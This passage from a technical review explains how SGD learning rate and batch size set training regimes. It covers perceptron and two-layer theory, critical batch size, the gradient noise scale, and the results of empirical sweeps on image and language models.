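where $c$ is a random number of order one that measures how strongly the useless weights push this example the wrong way. Since $w_\perp$ is proportional to $T\sqrt d$, the first term in the bracket is of order $\kappa/T$. At temperatures far above $\kappa$ that term is negligible, and the closest example, at distance $P^{-\gamma}$, forces $w_1$ up to about $TP^{\gamma}$ (leaving out factors of $d$). Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, derived this exponent from the statistics of extreme values, and their simulated perceptrons followed it closely.

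When the temperature is far below $\kappa$, the margin term dominates. The condition then reduces to $w_1|x_1|\ge\kappa\sqrt d$, which does not depend on temperature, and SGD gives the same result as gradient descent. The change happens at a critical temperature $T_c$ proportional to $\kappa$. In simulations, the final $w_\perp$ was proportional to $T$ above $T_c$ and to $\kappa$ below it.

### The first step and the critical batch size

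Because the weights start at zero, every example has a loss at the first step, and the useful weight jumps to a value proportional to $\eta$. If that jump is small compared with the final value $TP^\gamma=\eta P^\gamma/B$, the run has time to settle into the noisy growth described above. If the jump is larger, the run has already overshot that value and reaches zero loss without ever joining the noisy path. Setting the two equal, $\eta$ cancels and leaves

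$$B^*\sim P^\gamma .$$

Suppose that $P=16{,}384$, $\chi=1$ and $T=2$. Then $P^\gamma=128$, and ignoring constant factors the noisy path would end at $w_1\approx256$. A run with $B=8$ and $\eta=16$ starts with a jump to about 16 and has most of its growth ahead of it. A run with $B=2{,}048$ and $\eta=4{,}096$ has the same temperature and overshoots by a factor of 16 at once. The formula fixes how $B^*$ grows, and leaves the constant in front open. In simulations with this $P$ and $\chi$, the change came at a batch size of about 512. (Those runs used momentum, which in this model acts like a larger learning rate.)

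The value of $P^\gamma$ depends heavily on $\chi$:

| $\chi$ | $\gamma$ | $P^\gamma$ for $P=16{,}384$ | $P^\gamma$ for $P=65{,}536$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 256 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | about 49 | about 84 |
| 4 | 0.2 | about 7 | about 9 |

This critical batch size has a different origin from the limit on the parabola. There the temperature rule failed when $\eta$ reached $2/\lambda$, so the batch size at which it failed depended on the temperature. The perceptron's hinge loss has no curvature between its kinks, so it puts no such cap on $\eta$, and the rule fails at the same $B^*$ for every temperature. On a map with $B$ on the horizontal axis and $\eta$ on the vertical axis, the parabola's boundary is horizontal and the perceptron's is vertical. An experimenter who sees the rule fail at large batches at one temperature needs to repeat the test at other temperatures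 to tell which mechanism is responsible.

### Three phases and the alignment map

To draw the map for any network, Sclocchi and Wyart measure the alignment, the average of $yf$ over the test examples, at the end of training. For the perceptron, this average is proportional to $w_1$.

In noise-dominated SGD, the alignment depends on $\eta$ and $B$ only through $T$, so points of equal alignment lie on diagonals. In first-step-dominated SGD it depends only on $\eta$, and in gradient descent it depends on neither. The line $T=T_c$ separates noise-dominated SGD from gradient descent, and the line $B=B^*$ separates noise-dominated SGD from first-step-dominated SGD. The boundary between gradient descent and first-step-dominated SGD is horizontal at $\eta\sim\kappa P^\gamma$, where the first step is large enough that the margin does not matter. All three lines meet at one point.

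Varying $B$ at a single $\eta$ isn't enough to identify the phases, because as $B$ increases the alignment falls and then levels off whether the run passes into gradient descent or into the first-step phase. Raising $\eta$ distinguishes the two, because the value at which the alignment levels off rises only in the first-step phase. The course of training also helps identify the phases. At $\eta=512$, the perceptron's useful weight grew throughout training when $B$ was small, and reached its final value in one step when $B$ was large.

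Test error is less simply related to the phases. After one large step, the ratio $w_1/w_\perp$ is about $\sqrt B$, and if $\chi$ is at least 1, a large enough batch can fit the whole training set in that step. In a simulation of this perceptron with $\chi=1$, full-batch training came close to zero loss after its first step, and the lowest test error on the map was at full batch, where there is no gradient noise.

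The first-step phase exists only because the effect of the first step persists throughout training with vanilla SGD. When Sclocchi and Wyart added weight decay with a small coefficient $\Lambda$, large-batch runs reached the same solution as small-batch runs at the same temperature after a time of order $1/\Lambda$. Runs stopped earlier still showed the first-step phase.

### Tests on deep networks

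Both deep networks used the same hinge loss and a constant learning rate, and were trained until the loss reached zero, with five random initialisations per setting. One had five fully connected hidden layers of 128 neurons and classified MNIST digits as even or odd. The other was a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images as animals or non-animals.

With a very small margin, $\kappa=2^{-15}$, both networks' maps had the perceptron's three regions, and the test error differed between regions. The fully connected network's alignment also grew slowly when $B$ was small and quickly when $B$ was large, although the quick growth took a few steps instead of one.

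Sclocchi and Wyart then measured how $B^*$ grows with $P$. They plotted alignment against batch size for several training-set sizes and rescaled the batch axis by a power of $P$ until the bends in the curves lined up. The power $\gamma$ was 0.2 for MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Inverting $\gamma=1/(1+\chi)$ gives $\chi\approx4$ for MNIST and $\chi\approx1.5$ for CIFAR-10. An earlier study had estimated $\chi$ from how well kernel regression learns these datasets and found 6 and 1.5.

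The agreement on CIFAR-10 is good, but the method is crude. Sclocchi and colleagues obtained their exponents by the same kind of matching and estimated an error of about $\pm0.2$. With an error that large, the MNIST exponent of 0.2 would be compatible with no dependence on $P$.

The account is less accurate with a large margin, $\kappa=1$. The network's output starts near zero and must grow to the size of the margin, so the weights and their gradients increase together in an early period of inflation. The perceptron has no such period, so the size of its first step is a poor predictor of the network's behaviour. In the fully connected network, the alignment no longer built up in the first few steps at large $B$. The three regions were still recognisable when their boundaries were drawn where the relative change in the weights was 1.3 times (MNIST) or 1.5 times (CIFAR-10) its value at very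 small $\eta$. The measured exponents of $B^*$ rose to 0.4 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the formula still held, MNIST would now have $\chi=1.5$ instead of 4, even though the images are the same. The exponent must therefore depend on how the network trains as well as on the data.

The link with performance also held for only one of the two networks. The fully connected network had its lowest test error in the noise-dominated region, with or without early stopping (keeping the weights from the point in training with the lowest test error). For the convolutional network, early stopping removed most of the differences in test error, and gradient descent did as well as noise-dominated SGD. Gradient noise seems to have protected the convolutional network against overfitting, which early stopping can also do.

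### Noise against initialisation scale

A very small margin has another effect, which Sclocchi and colleagues had studied earlier. They multiplied the network's output by a factor $\alpha$, which for the hinge loss amounts to a margin of $1/\alpha$. With a large $\alpha$, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. This is called the lazy regime. With a small $\alpha$, the weights have to move a long way, and the network can learn features, meaning internal representations suited to the task. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 1,024 examples at many values of $\alpha$ and the temperature $T$, with a fixed batch size small enough that only the temperature mattered.

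Both networks had their lowest test error in the feature-learning regime, at temperatures not far below the level where training diverged. That level fell with $\alpha$, and a rough argument explains the rate. In a network with $H$ hidden layers, the output scales as the weights to the power $H+1$, and it has to reach $1/\alpha$, so the weights grow to about $\alpha^{-1/(H+1)}$. The gradient scales as the weights to the power $H$, and the effect of the noise as $T$ times the weights to the power $2H-1$. The two become comparable at

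$$T\sim\alpha^{(H-1)/(H+1)} .$$

For $H=5$ the exponent is 2/3, so reducing $\alpha$ by a factor of eight lowers the highest usable temperature by a factor of four. The measured boundaries followed this rule in both networks.

Raising the temperature and lowering $\alpha$ both take a network out of the lazy regime, but they can have opposite effects on test error. In the lazy convolutional network with 1,024 examples, raising the temperature increased the error until training diverged. With more examples, the error first rose with temperature and then fell. Sclocchi and colleagues could not explain this reversal. They also point out that every solution with zero hinge loss is flat, so the common explanation that SGD finds flatter minima can't account for any of these differences.

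Lazy networks also have a critical temperature, but it depends on the number of training examples $P$, whereas the perceptron's $T_c$ depends only on the margin. In six combinations of network and dataset, the change in the weights relative to their initial size grew roughly in proportion to $T$ and to $P$ raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.6. Test error began to improve at about the temperature where this relative change reached order one and the network stopped being lazy. That temperature fell approximately as $P^{-0.5}$, so with four times as many examples, noise began to help at half the temperature. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) later mapped temperature against the spread of the initial weights instead of the output scale.

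### Two-layer networks in high dimension

A separate line of theory also uses a teacher and a student, but gives both a hidden layer and lets the input dimension $d$ go to infinity. In this work, choosing a learning rate means choosing how $\eta$ scales with $d$. For example, if $\eta\propto d^{-1/2}$, multiplying $d$ by 100 divides $\eta$ by 10. The batch size $B$ may also grow as a power of $d$. Each step uses fresh examples, so there is no fixed training set of size $P$, and the total number of examples is $B$ times the number of steps.

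Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, fixed $B=1$ and varied $\eta$ and the number $p$ of hidden neurons. They tracked the overlaps between the student's weights and the teacher's, which determine the test loss. Each example changes these overlaps through a learning term of order $\eta/(pd)$ and a noise term of order $\eta^2/(p^2d)$. The ratio of the noise term to the learning term, $\eta/p$, decides the regime.

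If $\eta/p$ shrinks as $d$ grows, the noise disappears in the limit and the student can learn the teacher perfectly, even from noisy labels. If $\eta/p$ stays constant, the loss levels off at a value proportional to $\eta$ and to the variance of the label noise. If $\eta/p$ grows, but more slowly than $\sqrt d$, noise dominates and the student's overlap with the teacher stays at its initial value. Beyond that, the deterministic equations no longer apply. Perfect learning takes on the order of $dp/\eta$ examples, so it needs the least data when $\eta/p$ shrinks only slowly.

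In simulations with $\eta\propto d^{-1/2}$ and a fixed width, the final loss scaled as a power of $d$, with an exponent between $-0.46$ and $-0.50$. The predicted exponent was $-0.5$. But the phase boundaries are sharp only in the limit of large $d$. At $d=100$, runs in the region where noise should prevent learning ended with about the same loss as runs on the plateau line.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, also considered batch size. They asked how many steps a student needs before its overlap $m$ with the teacher's direction is no longer negligible. A random start gives $m\approx d^{-1/2}$. How hard it is to leave this start depends on the information exponent $\ell$, the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of the teacher's function. Near $m=0$, the average gradient towards the teacher is proportional to $m^{\ell-1}$, so it is very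 small when $\ell$ is large.

A step of SGD adds about $\eta m^{\ell-1}$ to the overlap, and noise in the other directions removes about $\eta^2(d/B)m$. For the overlap to grow from $m\approx d^{-1/2}$, the learning rate must stay below roughly

$$\eta\sim B\,d^{-\ell/2},$$

which is a cap on the temperature. The escape then takes about $d^{\ell-1}/B$ steps, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps and uses the same amount of data. This works up to $B\sim d^{\ell/2}$, where the capped learning rate reaches order one. At larger learning rates the student's own output adds a strong, erratic shrinkage to its weights, so $\eta$ has to stop growing. The limit on $\eta$ thus rises in proportion to $B$ and then flattens, as it does for parabolas whose curvature differs between examples, although the quantity that sets the corner is now the difficulty of the task.

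Suppose $\ell=3$ and $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $B=1$ the student needs about 10,000 steps and 10,000 examples, and with $B=1{,}000$ about 10 steps and the same 10,000 examples. With $B=5{,}000$ it still needs about 10 steps, so it uses 50,000 examples. With a batch of around $d^\ell$, or a million examples, a single very large step is enough. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that plain SGD can keep its speed-up beyond $d^{\ell/2}$ with a correlation loss in place of the squared loss, which removes the student's interaction with itself. In simulations with $\ell=3$, this version escaped in a region of the map where ordinary SGD stayed stuck.

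Their other map assumes that the student already has a substantial overlap with the teacher. They derive that the ratio of the noise term to the learning term is of order $d\,\eta/B$, so the boundary between learning and noise is a line of constant temperature, $T\sim1/d$. Batch size and learning rate again trade off exactly, provided $\eta$ shrinks as $d$ grows.

Even for a single linear neuron, the largest stable learning rate rises with $B$ and then flattens. According to *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026), it flattens at a batch size of about the effective rank of the inputs, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. This batch size does not depend on the labels.

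### Reused examples, extra layers and curvature

Real training passes over the same images many times, which can change the role of the learning rate. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) analysed a student that takes two steps in a row on the same example. The second step then contains powers of the label, such as $y^2$, multiplied by powers of the first step's learning rate. Some powers of the label point to the teacher's direction much more clearly than the label itself. If the first learning rate is large enough for these terms to matter, the number of examples needed drops abruptly. For a polynomial teacher with $\ell=3$, it falls from about $d^2$ to about $d$, apart from logarithms. This regime boundary therefore depends on the learning rate, and it can't appear in a theory that uses each example once.

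The perceptron model handles a finite training set, but it has one layer and is linear in its weights, so it is always lazy. Adding depth alone doesn't simply restore the missing behaviour. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks with several layers but no nonlinearity, which learn the components of a task one after another. In its experiments, noise seems to change only how fast the network learns each component, whereas in the perceptron it changes the final weights. Without label noise, the gradient noise along a component of the deep linear network vanishes once the network has learned that component.

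The perceptron's teacher also labels every example correctly, so weight decay could only raise the perceptron's test error, and the model has no wrong labels to fit. Its lack of curvature is a more serious gap for studying large learning rates. Some deep networks with $\kappa=1$ diverged when $\eta$ was too large, and the perceptron theory has no boundary for that. The only estimate of such a boundary in these papers is the rough scaling of the maximum temperature with $\alpha$, which compares the strength of the noise with that of the gradient and ignores the curvature of the loss.

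## Experiments that vary the batch size and retune the learning rate

In the solvable models, the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size until something limits it, such as the curvature of the parabola or the size of the first step in the perceptron. Testing this on a deep network requires retuning the learning rate at each batch size, because a bad result with a rate tuned at a different batch size may only mean that the rate was wrong. Experimenters usually fix a training budget, train at many learning rates for each batch size, and keep the best. They then plot the best rate, the final loss and the test accuracy against $B$. With a fixed number of epochs, the temperature rule predicts that the loss and accuracy stay flat while the best rate rises in proportion to $B$. The noise-dominated regime ends where this pattern breaks.

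### The two regimes as measured

Smith and colleagues ran such a sweep on CIFAR-10 with a 16-4 Wide-ResNet, a residual network with 16 layers, each four times the standard width. Every run lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate constant for the first 100 and then halved every 10, so the initial rate fixed the whole schedule. At each rate they trained 15 networks, dropped the worst three and averaged the rest. This keeps a few failures from distorting the averages, but it hides how often a setting fails. They also checked that the best rate never lay at the edge of the grid of learning rates.

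With vanilla SGD, test accuracy was the same at every batch size up to about 512 and fell at larger ones. The best learning rate was proportional to $B$ up to the same point and constant beyond it. The final training loss also changed at that point. Smith and colleagues had thought the transition might be gradual and were surprised at how sharp it was.

Practitioners call the first part of this pattern, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the linear scaling rule. It became popular after Goyal and colleagues (2017) used it to train an image classifier at batch sizes from 64 to 8,192 with no loss of accuracy, though it failed for them at larger batches.

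Smith and colleagues also compared plain SGD with SGD with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and multiplies it by a factor $m$ at every step. Over the course of training, each gradient is multiplied by a total of $\eta(1+m+m^2+\dots)=\eta/(1-m)$, the effective learning rate. With $m=0.9$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an effective rate of 1. If the steps are small, the gradient hardly changes while the sum builds up, so the two methods should perform alike at the same effective rate. If the steps are long, the weights jump back and forth along the sharpest directions, and successive gradients partly cancel in the sum. Momentum therefore remains stable at higher effective rates than plain SGD.

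This makes momentum a useful diagnostic. If tuned momentum does no better than tuned vanilla SGD, curvature probably isn't what limits the run. On the Wide-ResNet, the two methods matched up to a batch size of about 512, and momentum was better beyond it. A smaller test used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Batch size | Best rate, vanilla SGD | Test accuracy (%) | Best effective rate, momentum | Test accuracy (%) |
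|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 77.0 | 1 | 77.0 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 76.7 | 4 | 76.8 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 76.1 | 16 | 76.8 |

Each entry comes from a single run, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The best learning rates are more informative. At batch size 4,096, the best rate for plain SGD is only half of what the linear scaling rule gives, while the best rate with momentum still follows the rule.

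The boundary between the regimes differs widely across networks. When Smith and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the same Wide-ResNet, performance began to degrade at a batch size of about 8 with vanilla SGD and about 256 with momentum. Under vanilla SGD, a batch size of 128 is therefore noise-dominated with batch normalisation and curvature-dominated without it.

For an LSTM language model, the best learning rate rose as the square root of $B$ before levelling off, instead of following the linear rule. Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because consecutive mini-batches of running text aren't independent, which violates an assumption behind the rule. Vanilla SGD and SGD with momentum still gave similar results at small batch sizes, so similar results from the two methods don't guarantee that only $\eta/B$ matters.

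### Steps to a target error

A fixed epoch budget works well for finding where the noise-dominated regime ends, but it is a poor way to study larger batches, which get so few steps that they do worse on every measure. Shallue and colleagues instead measured how many steps each batch size needs to reach a chosen validation error. They trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. For most combinations, they drew 100 non-diverging settings of the learning rate and other training parameters at every batch size, and counted the steps the fastest run needed.

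All the curves had the same shape. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed to reach the target error, then cut it by less than half, and eventually didn't reduce it at all. Depending on the problem, the halving stopped at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, and the reductions stopped altogether at one between about 512 and 65,536. A slight change in the target error moved a curve up or down but hardly changed the batch sizes at which it bent.

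In the first stretch, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and so leaves the number of epochs unchanged. This stretch therefore corresponds to the flat part of an epoch-budget sweep, but it doesn't establish the linear scaling rule. The best effective learning rate tended to rise with $B$, but it often followed neither a linear nor a square-root rule, and in some cases it fell at large batches. For one language model, but not for ResNet-50, the fastest settings were very close to those where training diverged, so small tuning errors there can cause divergence.

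Momentum again made no difference at small batch sizes and a large difference at larger ones. On CIFAR-10 with an 8-layer residual network, the first stretch ended at a batch size of 16 for vanilla SGD and at 256 for Nesterov momentum. The number of training examples mattered much less. Random subsets of MNIST of different sizes gave almost the same curves, whereas the perceptron's critical batch size $B^*$ grows with $P$. However, $B^*$ marks a change in the solution that training reaches, while these curves show training speed.

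Shallue and colleagues point out some weaknesses of their method. They set the search ranges by hand, and small batches get more validation checks and so more chances of a good score by chance. Recording the fastest of 100 trials also doesn't show whether the other 99 came close.

### The gradient noise scale

Such sweeps are expensive, and McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to predict the result from a single run. They start from one step. Let $g=\nabla L$ be the full gradient, $H$ the Hessian and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the examples' gradients. Expanding the loss to second order gives its expected value after a step as

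$$L-\eta|g|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\left(g^\top Hg+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

The learning rate that minimises this is

$$\eta_{\rm opt}=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\rm noise}/B},\qquad \eta_{\max}=\frac{|g|^2}{g^\top Hg},\qquad B_{\rm noise}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{g^\top Hg}.$$

$B_{\rm noise}$ is the gradient noise scale, which differs from the older "noise scale" $\eta(P/B-1)$, a measure of temperature. The best learning rate and the largest possible fall in the loss per step have the same denominator. Both grow in proportion to $B$ when $B$ is far below $B_{\rm noise}$ and are constant when $B$ is far above it.

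The Hessian is awkward to compute. If it were a multiple of the identity matrix, it would cancel and leave the simplified noise scale,

$$B_{\rm simple}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|g|^2},$$

which compares the total variance of the examples' gradients with the squared length of their average. McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic but found that the two versions usually differ only by a small factor.

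Estimating $B_{\rm simple}$ takes almost no extra computation when several processors share a batch. A mini-batch gradient has an expected squared length of $|g|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, so measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations for $|g|^2$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. The gradient on a single processor gives the small-batch measurement, and the average over all processors gives the large-batch one. If the squared length is 5 at $B=32$ and 1.5 at $B=256$, then $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)=3.5/(1/32-1/256)=128$ and $|g|^2=1$, so $B_{\rm simple}=128$. Single measurements are very noisy, so McCandlish and colleagues average both estimates over many steps before taking the ratio.

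Over a whole run, the same reasoning gives a formula for steps-to-target curves. A run at batch size $B$ needs

$$S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\rm crit}}{B}\right)$$

steps, where $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps with an enormous batch. This $B_{\rm crit}$ is the critical batch size for training speed. With $S_{\min}=1{,}000$ and $B_{\rm crit}=500$, a batch of 50 needs 11,000 steps and 550,000 examples. A batch of 500 needs 2,000 steps and a million examples, and a batch of 5,000 needs 1,100 steps and 5.5 million examples. At $B_{\rm crit}$ itself, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

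McCandlish and colleagues fitted this formula to full sweeps with retuned learning rates and compared $B_{\rm crit}$ with the noise scale measured during one well-tuned run. These are some of the averages over training:

| Task | $B_{\rm crit}$ from sweeps | $B_{\rm simple}$ from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on house numbers | 40 | 2 |
| MNIST | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 30,000 |
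| Language model (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 1v1, a video game (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale gets the broad ordering of tasks right across five orders of magnitude, but it can be wrong by a factor of 20 for a single task. Most of these runs used momentum or an adaptive optimiser, but the MNIST runs and a set of runs on house-number images used plain SGD. In the house-number runs, the best learning rate rose linearly with $B$ and then levelled off, as the formula predicts.

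Both quantities typically grew by a factor of ten or more during training, because the average gradient shrinks faster than the noise. On ImageNet, $B_{\rm crit}$ was about 1,000 at the start and averaged 15,000 over training, so a batch of 4,096 is above $B_{\rm crit}$ at first and below it later.

The noise scale also depends on the temperature $T = \eta/B$. In the house-number runs, McCandlish and colleagues cut $\eta/B$ to a sixteenth for half an epoch by lowering $\eta$, raising $B$ or doing both. Each change raised the noise scale about 16-fold, and it returned to roughly its old value afterwards. On the parabola, the noise scale also varies with temperature. It is about $2/(\lambda T)$ once the weight has settled, which is the same batch size at which the temperature rule breaks down. A noise scale measured at too low a learning rate therefore overestimates the useful batch size.

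### What newer studies confirm and revise

Most work on critical batch size since 2025 concerns large language models trained with Adam or its variants, so it bears only indirectly on plain SGD. The basic finding that larger batches give diminishing returns has held up. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that runs with different batch sizes matched after the same number of training samples, except at the two largest sizes, 2,048 and 4,096.

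The noise scale has done less well as a predictor. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Starting from a saved copy of the model, the researchers trained several branches on 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) each, with progressively larger batches and correspondingly larger learning rates. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. The simplified noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend, in contrast to the rough agreement of 2018. Adam and badly conditioned curvature are plausible reasons, since both violate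 the assumptions behind $B_{\rm simple}$. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats the noise scale as an intuition about where the bend lies, not an exact estimate.

In the formula above, a run uses $S_{\min}(B+B_{\rm crit})$ examples, so a batch size of one always uses the fewest. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that this contradicts sweeps of language models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, where the best batch size grows with the amount of data. His fit to one large set of runs gives a best batch of $0.667\,D^{0.566}$ tokens for $D$ training tokens, or about 300,000 for 10 billion tokens and 1.1 million for 100 billion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise report a minimum batch size below which a model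 never reaches a given loss. With plain SGD, however, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy was flat at small batches.

The learning rate also scales differently under Adam, which divides each gradient component by its recent typical size. When noise dominates, that size shrinks as $1/\sqrt B$, so the effective step size already grows as $\sqrt B$ and the learning rate needs to grow only as $\sqrt B$ for the total to be linear in $B$. Language-model experiments reviewed in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) found roughly this square-root growth, and *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured an exponent of 0.56.

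The critical batch size of a single model can depend on the target metric. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), it was about 570 when the target was a loss and about a third of that when the target was a ranking score that puts most weight on the top results.

Recent theory for plain least-squares regression supports the older explanation of the bend. In *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026), the number of steps needed to reach a target falls as $1/B$ until the batch size is a few times larger than the one at which the scaled learning rate reaches the stability limit. Scaling the rate further slows training.

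### Growing the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

Practitioners usually lower the learning rate in stages during training. If only the temperature matters, raising the batch size by the same factor should have the same effect. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* reports a direct test of this rule with a 16-4 Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. One schedule divided the learning rate by five at each stage, another multiplied the batch size by five, and a hybrid increased the batch size once and then lowered the learning rate.

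With momentum, the three training-loss curves were almost identical when plotted against epochs. The test-accuracy curves nearly coincided whether the optimizer was SGD with momentum, Adam or vanilla SGD. Growing the batch cut the number of updates from about 80,000 to 29,000. Starting with a fivefold larger learning rate and batch cut the number to under 6,500, with a median accuracy over five runs of 94.2 per cent, against 94.3 for the original schedule. In both of these schedules the batch size stopped growing at 5,120, a tenth of the training set, because the rule requires batches much smaller than $P$.

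The curves agree throughout training, which is stronger evidence than matching final accuracies. The evidence is weakest for vanilla SGD, where lowering the learning rate after the first stage brought no clear benefit, so the curves might agree only because the later stages don't matter. The schedules also stay within the range where the rule should hold, so they don't test what happens outside it.

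### Do small batches generalise better?

Keskar and colleagues revived this question in 2016. Shallue and colleagues report that Keskar's group trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with one small and one large batch size, and that the large batch did worse on test data even after the training error had stopped improving. Keskar's group attributed the gap to sharp minima.

The experiment had several weaknesses. It used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, and it probably computed the batch-normalisation statistics over the whole batch, which can itself lower accuracy at large batches. Augmenting the data with altered copies of the images removed the accuracy gap between the two batch sizes. Hoffer and colleagues (2017) also removed the gap, at batch sizes up to 4,096, by computing those statistics over a fixed number of examples and scaling the learning rate with $\sqrt B$.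 Shallue and colleagues concluded that differences in tuning and compute budgets explain much of the disagreement between studies, and they found no evidence that larger batches necessarily do worse.

Smith and colleagues replied with a fixed number of steps, which gives large batches every chance to fit the training set. They trained the Wide-ResNet with momentum for 9,765 updates at each batch size and retuned the learning rate each time:

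| Batch size | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss | Best effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 94.2 | 0.171 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 94.9 | 0.058 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 94.7 | 0.025 | 16 |
| 8,192 | 94.6 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 92.5 | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 89.9 | 0.039 | 32 |

At a batch size of 16,384, the training loss is a third of its value at 2,048, but the test accuracy is 2.4 points lower. Slow optimisation can't explain this drop in accuracy, and Smith and colleagues found that stopping earlier didn't help. However, test accuracy peaks at quite a large batch size, so the result doesn't support the idea that smaller batches are always better. The size of the effect also depends on the task. The LSTM's test score got much worse at large batch sizes while its training score improved, but an autoencoder on MNIST hardly changed.

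Smith and colleagues also varied the training time at a fixed batch size of 64. As it grew from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold, while the rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved. If large learning rates only sped up training, they should have become unnecessary with more epochs. They infer that there is a best temperature early in training, whatever the number of epochs.

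Gradient noise seems to be one regulariser among several, so whether small batches generalise better depends on what else the training recipe contains. Shallue and colleagues could not get ResNet-50 to 25 per cent error on ImageNet at batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers. A stronger weight penalty and added gradient noise had both failed. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batches and had no visible effect at small ones. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with the full batch at every step and matched a strong SGD baseline after adding explicit regularisation.

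### What final results leave out

A tuned sweep reports only the best learning rate for each batch size, so it leaves out runs at higher and lower rates, which may behave quite differently. The best rate can also reveal little about how training proceeded. In the fixed-step table, batches of 4,096 and 8,192 reach nearly the same accuracy at effective rates of 16 and 4, respectively, but the table doesn't show whether the two runs took similar paths.

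At several points in some training runs, McCandlish and colleagues searched along the direction of the weight update for the step that would reduce the loss most. Training at a fixed learning rate often settled into taking steps about twice that length, across learning rates spanning several orders of magnitude. On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, a step twice the best length corresponds to a learning rate of $2/\lambda$, the stability limit, and leaves the loss unchanged. The networks were still learning, so McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the weights were oscillating rapidly along the sharpest directions while the loss fell along others.

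## Experiments that fix the learning rate and sort runs by loss and accuracy

Another design keeps every run instead of only the best one. The experimenter trains many copies of one network, each at its own constant learning rate, and sorts the runs by the shape and endpoints of their loss and accuracy curves. Some runs fit the training set almost perfectly, some stall at a higher loss, and some never do better than guessing. A regime boundary is a learning rate at which one of these outcomes replaces another. The design takes little compute because it needs no curvature measurements. But the sorting can depend on how long the runs last, and most of these studies used a single batch size.

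### Large steps and small steps

*The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training* (Leclerc and Madry, 2020) defines the large-step regime by the highest learning rate that doesn't make training diverge, and the small-step regime by the highest rate at which the loss still falls consistently. Practitioners who lower the rate in stages usually start near the first rate and finish near the second.

Their main example was VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network, with batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at a batch size of 256, with momentum factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. At $\eta=0.1$ the loss was very noisy. At $\eta=0.001$ it fell in almost every epoch, ended lower, and reached $3\times10^{-4}$ in half the time. But networks trained only at the smaller learning rate did worse on test data.

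More momentum made the final loss worse at $\eta=0.1$ and better at $\eta=0.001$. To see why, Leclerc and Madry measured two properties of the momentum vector. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which momentum pushes the weights and the run's final weight vector. Scale is the length of the momentum vector divided by that of the current gradient. If successive gradients point the same way, the scale approaches $1/(1-m)$.

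On a convex quadratic with curvatures from 1 to 100,000, the alignment quickly approached 1 and the scale approached $1/(1-m)$, as expected. In the network at $\eta=0.1$, momentum stayed nearly perpendicular to the direction of the final weights throughout. At the small learning rate, it built up more and pointed noticeably towards them.

Leclerc and Madry suggest that large steps keep moving the weights from one basin of the loss surface to another, so that momentum points towards places the run has already left. They present this as an informal argument, and the measurement doesn't establish it, because weights that bounce from side to side within a single valley would also produce gradients that cancel. The final weights of a noisy run are also just where it happened to stop, so there is little reason to expect momentum to point towards them.

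Repeating the experiments with full-batch gradients, which have no mini-batch noise, gave similar results, so the length of the steps matters more than the noise.

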